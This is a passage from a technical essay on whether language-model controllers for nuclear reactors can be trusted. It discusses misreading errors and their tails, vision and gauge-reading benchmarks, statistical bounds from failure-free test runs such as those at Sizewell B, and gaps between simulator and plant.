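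### From a misreading to a wrong action

A simple model shows what a misreading does. Let x be the reactor's power as a percentage of full power, r the target and e the error in the reading, so that the controller receives x + e. It moves the rods in proportion to the gap between the target and the reading. If a is the fraction of the apparent gap that one move closes (the controller's gain multiplied by the plant's response), then

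next x = x + a · (r − x − e)

The unwanted part of the move is −a · e. With a = 0.5, a reading that is 8 points too low adds 4 points of unwanted power. If the next reading is correct, the loop halves this excess at every step.

If the misreading persists, power settles at r − e, which is 8 points above the target, whatever the gain. Feedback can correct a badly chosen rod movement because the next measurement shows its effect, but it cannot correct the measurement itself. A frozen reading is worse. If power is 97, the target is 100 and the reading sticks at 97, the controller adds 1.5 points at every step. After nine steps power has reached 110.5, a severe excursion, while the reading is still 97.

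Average accuracy hides rare large errors. Two hypothetical camera systems each read power before a single move with a = 1, so any misreading causes an equal error in final power. System A is always off by 1 point. System B is exact in 98% of readings and off by 40 points in the other 2%.

| Error in final power, target 100% | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 |
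| 99th percentile | 1 | 40 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 1 | 16 |
| Severe excursions per 1,000 moves | 0 | 20 |

System B wins on the mean and on the 95th percentile, and no plant could use it.

The table contains two kinds of tail measure. A quantile is the error that a chosen share q of runs stays within:

Q(q) = the smallest ε for which P(E ≤ ε) ≥ q

A quantile ignores everything beyond it, which is why the 95th percentile misses System B's failures altogether. The mean error beyond the quantile, which statisticians call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, takes the size of those failures into account:

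M(q) = 1/(1 − q) · ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from q to 1

Lee and colleagues define the quantile but don't report the mean error beyond it. For their best model, the 99th-percentile error was 7.22% and no run had an error above 10%, so the mean error in the worst 1% of runs was between those two values. The 95th-percentile error must have been higher than the roughly 1% they report, since only 92.0% of runs had errors that small.

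### What the 50 to 53% figure measures

The figure almost certainly comes from *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on which the two best models at its release scored 53.1 and 49.6. It has 3,355 questions about 569 videos from computer simulation, a laboratory and the internet. Each question states one fact, such as an object's size or its speed at a given moment, and asks for another quantity in real units. The videos last two or three seconds, and the camera stays still.

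A viewer can solve such a question by working out a scale. If a billiard ball is 57.4 millimetres wide and spans 20 pixels, each pixel covers 2.87 millimetres. If the ball then crosses 200 pixels in a second, its speed is 57.4 centimetres per second. When objects move towards or away from the camera, the question also gives some distances. Li and colleagues tested 21 models, and ChatGPT-5.1 scored highest, at 53.1. People who answered a sample of the questions by eye averaged 55.6.

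QuantiPhy gives partial credit, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. It checks each answer against ten error tolerances, from 90% of the true value down to 5%, and awards the share that it meets. A model whose answers were always 45% off would score 50, as would one that was exactly right half the time and wildly wrong otherwise. Li and colleagues designed the benchmark because multiple-choice tests treat 3.1 metres and 31 metres as equally wrong for a car that is 3 metres long. Their own score gives zero to both 6 metres and 31 metres, so it is a poor measure of tail risk. (The formula on Li, Xiang and colleagues' 2026 project page has stricter tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, under which the model that is always 45% off would score 10. The leaderboard there repeats the scores from the paper.) The QuantiPhy Challenge (2026), a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference,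 ranked its entrants by the same kind of average, so a team gained nothing by reducing its largest errors.

Two further tests in the QuantiPhy paper matter more for control. On 161 questions, Li and colleagues removed the video and left the text. ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 39.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.9 to 46.1, while the older ChatGPT-5's rose from 34.2 to 50.8. They then restored the video but multiplied the value stated in the text by factors between 0.001 and 700, which changed the correct answer in proportion. ChatGPT-5.1 dropped to 15.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 29.9, because their answers stayed near everyday magnitudes. Lee and colleagues describe the loss from removing the video as marginal, which understates ChatGPT-5.1's 17-point drop. The rescaling result supports their argument better. A controller that gives a familiar value when its input has changed would fail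 when the plant became unusual, although the rescaling, which can make a car several kilometres long, is more extreme than the changes most plants would undergo.

The headline figure is also out of date. *SceneRuler* (He, Kang et al., 2026) reported in November that Google's Gemini-4-Carbon scored 62.4 on 158 QuantiPhy questions when asked directly. That score counts 11 missing answers as zeros. Leaving them out, as the original rules do, would give roughly 67. The paper's own system scored 70.9. In that system, GPT-6.1 writes a simple model of the scene, a fitting program adjusts sizes and speeds until the scene matches the video and obeys the laws of motion, and GPT-6.1 then answers using the result.

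The same program reports whether the video and the stated facts determine the requested quantity. They did in 47 of the 158 questions, and the final answers to those questions scored 78.1, compared with 67.9 for the rest. Such a flag would be valuable in a plant, but a controller that acted only when the flag was set would have acted on fewer than a third of these questions and still made sizeable errors on some of them.

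The weakness seems to be more in measuring from pictures than in knowing physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined PHYBench, a set of written problems up to olympiad level. Removing 13 faulty questions and correcting grading mistakes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 26.5% to 90.2%.

None of these results measures control. In a video test, the model only answers with a number. It doesn't act on its estimate and then look again, and it isn't penalized for answering late. The consequences of an error also depend on what the controller uses the estimate for. If power is 3 points below target and a system misjudges that gap by 20%, the resulting move is wrong by 0.6 points. If it misjudges the power itself by 20%, the move may be wrong by 20 points. A video score could therefore understate or overstate how well a camera-based controller would perform. The score of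 53 on QuantiPhy is not directly comparable with the 97.4% of rod commands within 5% of their target, because the tasks, inputs and scoring rules differ.

### Reading gauges

Gauge reading is much closer to what a perception-based controller would do in an older plant, where many instruments have no digital output. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,442 pictures of instruments, about half of them real photographs. On the photographs, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right unit 96.2% of the time but gave an acceptable value only 30.7% of the time. It scored 80.2% on digital displays and 31.5% on dials. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered "10:10" for 73% of the photographed clocks. A plant model with the same bias on a gauge that nearly always sits in its normal band would report a normal value during an accident, even though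 its average score had been excellent until then.

These models are now old, and gauge reading has improved quickly. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model for inspection robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which walks around a site and photographs instruments. The model's predecessor read 23% of the instruments in Google's test correctly. The new model read 86%, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code to work out the needle's position between two marks. Google and the FlagEval Team used different tests, so their figures do not form a single trend. At 93% accuracy, a robot that photographs 200 gauges would still misread about 14. Tail risk depends on how large the errors are, and Google has not said whether they are a single scale mark or half the dial.

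*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that by July the next version could handle ten kinds of instrument. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. This condition of use may reflect legal caution as much as test results, but an operator that set it aside would have to explain why in its safety case.

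A controller has to follow a moving needle, which is harder than reading a photograph. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) used a materials-testing machine to drive three instruments at known speeds and filmed 54 clips with a digital clock in the picture. They sent five frames per second to four models from OpenAI and Google. To pass, a model needed an average error of at most 5% of the range and a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true readings. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only on the plain linear gauge as it opened and closed, even though all four models could read the clock almost perfectly.

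In some failures, the reading stayed the same while the needle moved, and in others the reading froze for several frames and then jumped. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models examine a few frames and repeat the last value in between. In the simple loop above, a frozen reading is the error that drives power steadily away from the target. The models date from early 2026, and later ones may well do better, as newer models did with still photographs.

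In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the dial and its reading fixed and changed the viewpoint or lighting instead. Accuracy dropped sharply. In one small model, the internal representations of images showing the same reading under different light did not group together reliably, and those of 12:00 and 12:01 were hard to tell apart. They then retrained the model on synthetic dials, partly with a reward that grew as the answer came closer to the true value. After retraining, the model's internal representations matched a picture to another of the same reading 90.0% of the time, up from 77.3%, and its accuracy fell more slowly as viewing conditions worsened.

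In that experiment, Hu and colleagues gave a perception model domain training, with a reward based on the physical state, and it became more robust. A model can therefore be both domain-trained and perception-based, which complicates the comparison. Lee and colleagues' argument involves two changes at once, from general to specialised training and from pictures to numbers, and the evidence they cite cannot separate the effects of the two.

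Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel (2020) compared the two kinds of input more directly in *CURL*. They trained controllers for simulated robots from camera images, and these learned nearly as fast as controllers that received exact positions and velocities. But they compared average reward, and two controllers with the same average can have very different worst runs.

### Guarantees for controllers that use cameras

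It is possible to prove things about perception-based control. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, studied systems with known linear dynamics and a learned program that estimates the state from images. Their argument can be shown in the simple loop above. Suppose that the reading error never exceeds ε while power stays within a band around the target that the training images covered. If power is within ε of the target now, then after the next move its distance from the target is at most

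(1 − a) · ε + a · ε = ε

for any a between 0 and 1. Power therefore stays within ε of the target at every later step. If the band is at least that wide, the system never reaches states that the training images left out, and so the error bound continues to hold. Dean and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the designer chooses the controller partly to keep the system near its training data.

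This result is useful for a plant because it replaces a vague worry about cameras with a testable claim that the reading error stays below ε throughout the band. But the condition is demanding because it concerns the worst error, and 93% accuracy does not come close to establishing it. It also assumes that the picture depends on the plant's state as it did during training. Steam on the lens or a replaced lamp changes the picture without changing the power, and Hu and colleagues found large errors under that kind of change. An operator who relied on the proof would have to control the lighting or include its variation in the test of ε.

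### What a camera can show

A controller that receives only numbers cannot detect water on the floor, smoke in a cable room or a technician leaning on a valve unless an instrument converts these into numbers. It may also be unable to tell when an instrument is wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room light indicated only that the system had sent a relief valve the signal to close. Operators thought the valve had closed, but it kept losing coolant for more than two hours. A numeric input based on the same signal would have been just as misleading.

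Current models can catch some events of this kind. Hansen and Xu report that their robotics model uses raw video to detect spills, slips and misalignments during a task. In a separate test of finding the moment a critical event happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was 91.3% accurate and off by 0.96 seconds on average. A one-second delay in spotting a leak would hardly matter, but missing nearly one event in ten would.

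Sensor failures could account for most severe errors, as a hypothetical example shows. If a sensor has failed in 1 of every 1,000 manoeuvres, and a numeric controller makes a severe error in half of those but in only 1 of 10,000 manoeuvres with working sensors, then in a million manoeuvres it makes about 500 severe errors with a failed sensor and about 100 with working ones. A test with perfect sensors, such as the KOMODO runs, would find only the 100. A camera that revealed four out of five sensor failures in time would prevent about 400 of the 600 errors.

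In this example, the controller acts on a measured value, and the camera is used only to detect reasons to distrust that value or to stop. If the camera misses a leak, the plant is no worse off than it would be without the camera, and a false alarm causes an interruption. If the controller moved the rods based on the camera's reading, every error in that reading would affect the movement. The argument for cameras is therefore good, but it mostly supports using them alongside measurements and gives little support for replacing measurements with them.

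### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test has to vary the training and the input separately, which takes at least four controllers.

| | Numeric readings | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Domain training | A model like that of Lee and colleagues | An image model trained on the same simulator runs |
| General training only | A current general model that receives the readings as text | A current general model that receives pictures of the panel |

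The results would be easier to use if the comparison also included a well-tuned conventional controller, since a plant could always install one instead, and a domain-trained model with both kinds of input.

All the controllers should run the same simulated plant, with the same requests and the same time to respond. The simulator needs to return new readings after each move, which KOMODO does not do, and a graphics program would draw the instrument panel and the surrounding rooms from the simulator's state. The two domain-trained models in the table should get the same number of training runs and the same tuning effort. Every command should pass through the same action gate, an independent check that accepts or rejects each command before it reaches the plant. The experimenters should also record what each controller proposed before the gate acted, because a strict gate could otherwise hide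 the difference between a controller that often proposes unsafe commands and one that rarely does.

The choice of faults could determine which controllers score better. The camera controllers will do well if a tenth of the runs contain a leak that only a camera can show, but the numeric ones will if that tenth has glare on the dials instead. The experimenters should therefore publish results for each fault separately, covering at least a drifting sensor, a frozen sensor, a stuck rod bank, poor lighting and a visible leak. Anyone who wants a single figure can then weight these results by how often each fault occurs at a particular plant.

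The main score should be the largest deviation from the intended course of power during a run, because power can overshoot and still end near its target. For each controller and fault, the report would give the 99th percentile of that deviation, the mean of the deviations beyond it, and the number of severe excursions, each with a confidence interval. With 2,000 runs, about 20 lie beyond the 99th percentile, and a 95% confidence interval for that percentile extends from roughly the 30th-largest deviation to the 12th-largest. With 20,000 runs, about 200 lie beyond it, which is enough for a usable estimate of their mean.

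Because every controller faces the same 20,000 scenarios, the experimenters can compare any two with a paired bootstrap. They would draw scenarios at random with replacement, recalculate the difference in M(0.99) between the two controllers, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the true difference. The bootstrap cannot produce an error larger than the largest in the sample, so the experimenters should also report each controller's worst run.

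If both domain-trained controllers have clearly smaller error tails than the general controllers given the same input, the improvement comes from the training. If both numeric controllers do better than their camera counterparts, the improvement comes from measured values, and a general model with good sensors might do nearly as well as a specialised one. If the domain-trained camera controller matched the numeric one, that would be evidence against perception being the problem. If the numeric controllers did better on everything except leaks and failed sensors, a designer would have good reason to use measured values to move the rods and to let the camera system stop them.

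## What failure-free test runs can prove

The rod-command model trained on 100,000 examples made no severe excursions in 2,000 runs. A failure-free result like this puts an upper limit on the model's failure rate if the tests meet certain conditions.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a randomly chosen request. If the tests are independent, the agent passes one with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean sequence becomes. The bound is the value of p at which a clean sequence would have only some small probability α:

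(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 2,000 clean runs and α = 0.05, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/2,000), or about 0.15% per command. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one severe excursion, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.15%, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. The bound is approximately 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

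A rate of 0.15% is high for a plant. An agent that issued ten commands a day could make five severe excursions a year without contradicting the test. Stricter claims need many more clean runs:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests, 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
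| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, gives the same figures for 1 in 10,000, rounded to 46,000 tests for 99% confidence and 7,000 for 50%. ONR expects 95 to 99% confidence when an operator justifies a system, and accepts 50% for the best estimates used in a plant's overall risk calculation. It also considers 1 in 10,000 the best claim that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system.

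### The tests at Sizewell B

Nuclear engineers have relied on this arithmetic before. Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on England's east coast, has a primary protection system that runs on software and a secondary one made of simple hardware. According to ONR, the two together were allowed to fail at most about once in 10 million demands, typically 1 in 1,000 for the primary system multiplied by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. Multiplying the figures assumes that the two systems do not tend to fail on the same demands, which was justified mainly by the simplicity of the secondary system. It is still unclear whether two complex computer systems could ever be that independent.

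The tests therefore had to support a claim of only 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the scheme. The utility's simulator could produce the sensor readings of a plant emergency, and the parties agreed that these were statistically representative of real ones. The system had to respond correctly to 5,000 simulated demands in a row, a little more than the 4,603 in the table. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, report that dynamic tests were scheduled for the second half of 1992, with a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The statistical tests used one of the system's four divisions and did not include the voting between them.

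Accounts differ on how much the regulator relied on this demonstration. Littlewood and Wright write that the utility volunteered it and that it was not part of licensing. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also says the tests came after the licence. But Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, say the tests were part of a programme the regulator required. The earlier version is probably more reliable, since one of its authors took part in the discussions. In both versions, the tests were only part of the evaluation.

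Proposed test counts have since grown. For the UK EPR, the design under construction at Hinkley Point C, ONR's *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* records a proposal from EDF and AREVA for 5,000 tests on the real equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator as research. If all 50,000 ran without failure, they would support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, at 99% confidence.

### After a failure

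One failure weakens the statistical evidence surprisingly little. If one of the 2,000 rod-command runs had ended in a severe excursion, the 95% bound would have risen from 0.15% to 0.24%. For a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, Littlewood and Wright calculate that one failure raises the total number of tests required from 4,603 to 6,636.

A regulator will not accept safety software with a known fault, so the developer has to repair it and test again. Littlewood and Wright show that repeating the original test from the beginning is not always cautious, because an early failure is also evidence that the developers are less competent, or the problem harder, than assumed. By their calculation, a failure on the 1,000th demand should lengthen the next test to 5,635 failure-free demands, while a failure at the end of the first test would shorten it to 2,033. Both figures assume that the repair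 did not introduce a new fault. Littlewood later advised treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the tests since the repair.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test, so it will eventually pass if it can keep trying. Developers of learned models can fall into this trap without noticing, because they train many versions and keep the best. Suppose that 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 0.15%. Each has a 5% chance of completing 2,000 runs without failure, so the chance that at least one of them looks perfect is

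1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A developer who picks that version has to test it again on fresh requests before using the bound.

### Which tests count

The bound applies only to the operational profile, the distribution of situations that a system will meet in real use. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, requires the tests to follow this distribution. Bishop and Povyakalo work out what happens when they do not. They divide the demands into classes, where class i makes up a share pᵢ of real demands and receives nᵢ clean tests. The failure rate is then at most about

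max(pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

so the class with the fewest tests relative to its real frequency sets the bound. In their example, 3,000 clean tests in five classes support a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. One class received only six tests because the engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%, or 40 times the original. An extra 300 tests in that class alone would have kept it at 0.22%.

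The same calculation weakens the rod-command result. The success rates in that experiment imply that only about 380 of the 2,000 requests were for power changes under 10%. At a plant where such changes made up 95% of requests, the bound on severe excursions would be

(0.95/380) · 3 ≈ 0.75%

which is five times the headline figure, although no run failed. An operator can estimate the profile from plant records, but the agent may alter it. If it makes small corrections more often than the people it replaces, the old records will understate them.

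Test runs are easier to make independent for a protection system than for a control agent. A protection system normally resets after a shutdown, so it is in the same state at the start of every demand. ONR insists on identical starting states and considers statistical testing applicable only to systems that act on demand, not to those that run continuously. A control agent issues each command from the plant state left by the last one, including the xenon in the reactor, and earlier messages remain in the model's input. A thousand commands in one long session are therefore not a thousand independent tests. One way round this is to treat each eight-hour shift as one test and draw the plant state and the agent's memory afresh at the start. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one shift in 1,000 contains a failure then requires 2,995 failure-free shifts, or 2.7 years of continuous operation.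 A fast simulator could shorten that considerably.

Repeating a deterministic simulation adds no evidence. KOMODO is deterministic, and so is a language model that always picks the most probable token, so running one request 46,000 times counts as a single test. If the model picks tokens partly at random, repeats show how much its answers to that request vary, but not how it would handle other requests. The uncertainty that the bound measures comes from not knowing which situations will arise. Littlewood points out that a program that fails on one input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, and that the randomness lies in when that input next occurs.

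A deterministic agent can be tested on every possible input when there are few of them. In the main rod-command experiment, only the target power varied. If operators could request targets only in steps of 0.1 percentage points between a 50% cut and a 50% increase, there would be 1,001 possible requests. Running each one once would show, without any statistics, whether the agent fails on any of them for that simulator and starting point. Like the lookup table, this becomes impractical once other plant variables change too.

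A person or program must also recognise every failure. This is fairly simple for a protection system, since each simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. A control agent can fail in more ways, and some of them are easy to miss. If the checker notices only four-fifths of failures, the true bound is a quarter higher than the calculated one. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes a practical solution from EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. To test a replacement for an obsolete controller that vents steam pressure, engineers compared its behaviour with that of a model controller and the old one. The tests exposed a configuration error, and all of them passed after it was corrected.

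### When the model changes

Failure-free tests count only for the version tested, including its settings. In another of Kuball's examples, a device had to raise an alarm when strain changed by more than 60 units over seven seconds. It missed some changes just beyond that limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. The engineers knew the cause and changed only the setting, not the device's software, but they still ran a complete new set of tests, which produced no failures.

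Retraining a language model is a much larger change. With conventional software, engineers can see which lines of code changed. Retraining can alter parameters that the model uses for every answer, so a correction for one kind of request may spoil another. The two-position rod-command model illustrates this risk on a small scale, since it made severe excursions from the usual start where the original had made none. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) attributes the difficulty of predicting the effect of changes to the discontinuity of digital logic, and it was written about much simpler programs than language models.

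A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can change the parameters, the standing instructions or the way the program picks tokens, and the operator may not know because the control room screen will look the same. Any of these changes can void the test evidence. The plant therefore needs a fixed copy of the model and its settings, and the software must check the copy's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) before the agent may act.

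An update may not require repeating every simulation. The operator can give the new version all the stored test requests. If the model is deterministic and writes exactly the same command as before from the same starting state, the old simulation result still holds, so the operator needs to simulate only the changed commands. This works only if the developer kept the test requests out of the new version's training data and did not use them to choose between versions.

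### The limits of testing

Some industries need failure rates far below anything in the table. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as developers remove faults doesn't help much either. In the data the paper analyses, the last fault that had to be removed would take tens of thousands of years or more to appear.

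Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion for systems that run continuously. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of running a full year without one is about 10%. An observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of seeing a billion more.

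Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years instead of a million. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, but a reactor agent that issues a few rod commands a day might. At one minute per simulated manoeuvre, 46,050 runs would take 32 days on one processor or less than eight hours on a hundred, so the number of runs is not the main obstacle to claiming a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

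A larger obstacle is use outside the tested conditions. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, consider a program that recognises stop signs on German streets, in a car that may cross into France. They assume that the program always fails outside its tested scope, so that

overall failure rate ≤ t · (1 − s) + s

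where t is the bound from testing and s the probability of use outside the scope. With s = 0.05%, the overall bound can never fall below 1 in 2,000, even after a billion clean tests. For a plant, s would include faults and combinations of readings that nobody put into the profile, and it has to come largely from expert judgement. (Errors in the simulator are a separate problem, and more runs in the same simulator cannot reveal them.)

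### Adding prior grounds for confidence

Testing is seldom the only evidence, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with the rest. The engineer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few engineers can honestly specify a whole prior distribution, and one chosen for convenience may be optimistic in ways that are hard to see. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, and then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

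Suppose the target is 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the system misses the target but is as likely as possible to pass the tests anyway. After n clean tests, the odds that the system meets the target are

(0.9/0.1) · (0.99999/0.9999)ⁿ

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 tests instead of the 29,956 in the table. The result is also a direct probability about the failure rate, unlike the classical confidence level. But it depends heavily on the starting belief. If prior confidence is 50% instead of 90%, the method needs about 32,700 tests, more than the classical calculation. Even starting from 90%, the first 2,000 failure-free tests raise confidence only to 91.5%. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's argument that anyone who wants very high assurance from a feasible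 test must already have most of that assurance before testing.

The 90% therefore needs a good basis, such as the record of earlier systems built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this too. If nothing was known about a method beforehand and all m of its earlier products have succeeded, the expected chance that the next will succeed is (m + 1)/(m + 2). To reach 90%, a developer would need eight earlier control agents, all known to fail less than once in 100,000 commands. No such record exists for language models. Engineers can justify more prior confidence in a small, conventional checking program, because they can analyse its code.

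### Weighting failures by region

A learned component will usually fail some of its tests. Its overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each input region, weighted by how often each region occurs. The best rod-command model missed the 5% band in about 14% of small power changes and in none of the larger ones. That came to 2.65% of runs in the experiment's mix of requests, but it would come to 13.3% at a plant where 95% of requests were small.

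*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. It estimates the probability of a wrong answer to a random input by combining the operational profile with evidence of how often small changes to an input alter the answer. Its case studies include underwater and ground vehicles. The test for small changes suits classifiers because two nearly identical pictures should get the same label, but a rod controller would need a different test because a slightly different target should produce a slightly different command. Dividing six plant variables into ten levels each would also create a million regions, most of which would receive no tests.

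### Rare events and deliberate searches

When dangerous conditions are rare, testers can produce them more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. This is called importance sampling. Suppose that a rod bank sticks in 1 of every 1,000 manoeuvres. Among 2,000 ordinary tests there would be about two such cases. The testers instead make a bank stick in half of the runs, and the agent fails in 50 of those 1,000 and in none of the others. Since each failure comes from a condition that the tests exaggerated 500-fold, it counts for only 1/500 of a failure:

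50 · (0.001/0.5) / 2,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

This is a good estimate of the failures that stuck banks cause, but it doesn't bound all failures, because only 1,000 runs remain for normal conditions. If none of those runs fails, they show only that the failure rate in normal conditions is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The method is efficient where the testers already know what to look for.

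Splitting requires less knowledge of the cause. Testers run 1,000 manoeuvres, keep the 100 with the largest power deviations, and vary those to generate a new batch of 1,000 that still follows the operational profile. If they repeat this until a tenth of the fourth batch crosses the limit for a severe excursion, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, from only 4,000 runs. Splitting works well when large errors develop out of smaller ones. But a language model that drops a digit and writes 18 instead of 180 goes straight from a normal command to a very bad one, and the earlier batches may contain no sign of that error.

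A deliberate search aims only to find failures. A program might vary the request and the plant's state, favour changes that increase the deviation, and report 30 severe excursions in 10,000 attempts. The resulting 0.3% is not a failure rate, because a better search would raise it without any change to the agent. A search that finds nothing doesn't bound the failure rate either, because its attempts did not follow the operational profile. Kuball makes the same distinction in describing EDF Energy's practice. Engineers tested motor drives for gas circulators by restarting them at various speeds as they coasted down, and did not claim that these tests represented normal use or yielded a probability.

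Searches are still valuable for a safety case because each failure they find is a defeater that somebody has to answer. They can also help estimate a failure rate. If a search shows that the agent often fails when both rod banks start near step 140, the operator can look up how often the plant is in that state and run random tests there. If the state occurs in 1 of 500 manoeuvres and the agent fails in 20% of those tests, this weakness alone causes about one failure in 2,500 manoeuvres. The calculation doesn't hold if an attacker is trying to make the agent fail, because they would choose that state, or a message with the same effect, every time.

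## From the simulator to the operating plant

All the failure-free runs counted so far were in simulators, and a real core may respond differently to the same commands. An operator who wants to rely on simulator results therefore needs evidence that the simulator matches the plant. The next step is to test the agent on hardware, starting with equipment where a mistake would do little harm.

### Four gaps between simulator and plant

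The physics in a simulator can be wrong or incomplete. For example, PyRK models the core as a single point, so it cannot show power shifting to one side when a control rod enters the other. A simulator that omits xenon can be accurate for the first ten minutes but badly wrong several hours later.

Even a perfectly accurate simulator can't show how an agent behaves in plant states that nobody tested. Every run in the rod-command model's main test started from the same power and rod positions, and severe excursions appeared once its developers added a mirrored start. A real plant sometimes restarts eight hours after a shutdown, with xenon near its peak and, late in a fuel cycle, hardly any boron in the coolant. If the test runs left out that combination, their results don't apply to it. *GURU* (2026), a framework for AI agents in engineering, includes a microreactor prototype with a simplified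 physics model that predicts how power responds to rotating drums around the core. The design relies on this model only inside a certified domain of validity. An operator could similarly refuse a language model's commands outside the tested range, although that range is difficult to define when a dozen plant variables change together.

Sensors and actuators drift, stick and lag. PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, exceeded its licensed limit of 12 kilowatts several times between October 2019 and September 2020. Its operators believed it was running at 4 kilowatts when actual power was about 12 or more, according to the Campus Alert Archive, a website that collects campus incidents. The excess was far too small to damage the fuel. But a controller that held the displayed power at exactly 4 kilowatts would have appeared to work perfectly while the reactor ran at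 about three times that power.

Actuators fail at power plants too. *'No cause for worry'* (Hatfield, 2026) reported that operators manually shut down Unit 1 of the St. Lucie plant in Florida in August 2026 because control rods had dropped into the core. An agent that had never encountered a dropped rod in training might respond to the fall in power by withdrawing other rods to restore it. The dropped rod suppresses power mainly in its own part of the core, so withdrawing the others could overheat the fuel elsewhere.

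Simulators also tend to leave out people and procedures. A technician may take a power channel out of service for calibration, or operators may dilute the boron between two of the agent's commands. A command that was right when the agent wrote it may then be wrong by the time it reaches the plant. People contributed to the PUR-1 incident too, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also cited Purdue for inadequate surveillance testing.

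### The same command in a different core

Rod worth, the amount of reactivity that a rod or a single step of movement removes, shows how a modest mismatch becomes a wrong final power. Engineers measure it in pcm, where 1 pcm is a reactivity of 0.00001. Suppose that in the simulator each step of a bank removes 25 pcm, and that temperature feedback gives back 15 pcm for every percentage point by which power falls. Power settles when the two balance:

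points of power lost = steps · (worth per step) / (feedback per point)

To cut power from 100% to 80%, the agent inserts 12 steps, because 12 · 25/15 = 20. The table gives the result of the same command in four hypothetical cores.

| Core | Worth per step | Feedback per point | Final power | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 25 pcm | 15 pcm | 80% | 0% |
| Rods 20% stronger | 30 pcm | 15 pcm | 76% | 5.0% |
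| Feedback 20% weaker | 25 pcm | 12 pcm | 75% | 6.3% |
| Both | 30 pcm | 12 pcm | 70% | 12.5% |

Either change alone leaves an error of 5 or 6%, but the two together cause a severe excursion. In real plants, feedback is weaker early in a fuel cycle, when the coolant contains more boron. As the water heats up and expands, it carries some of the boron out of the core, which partly cancels the stabilising effect.

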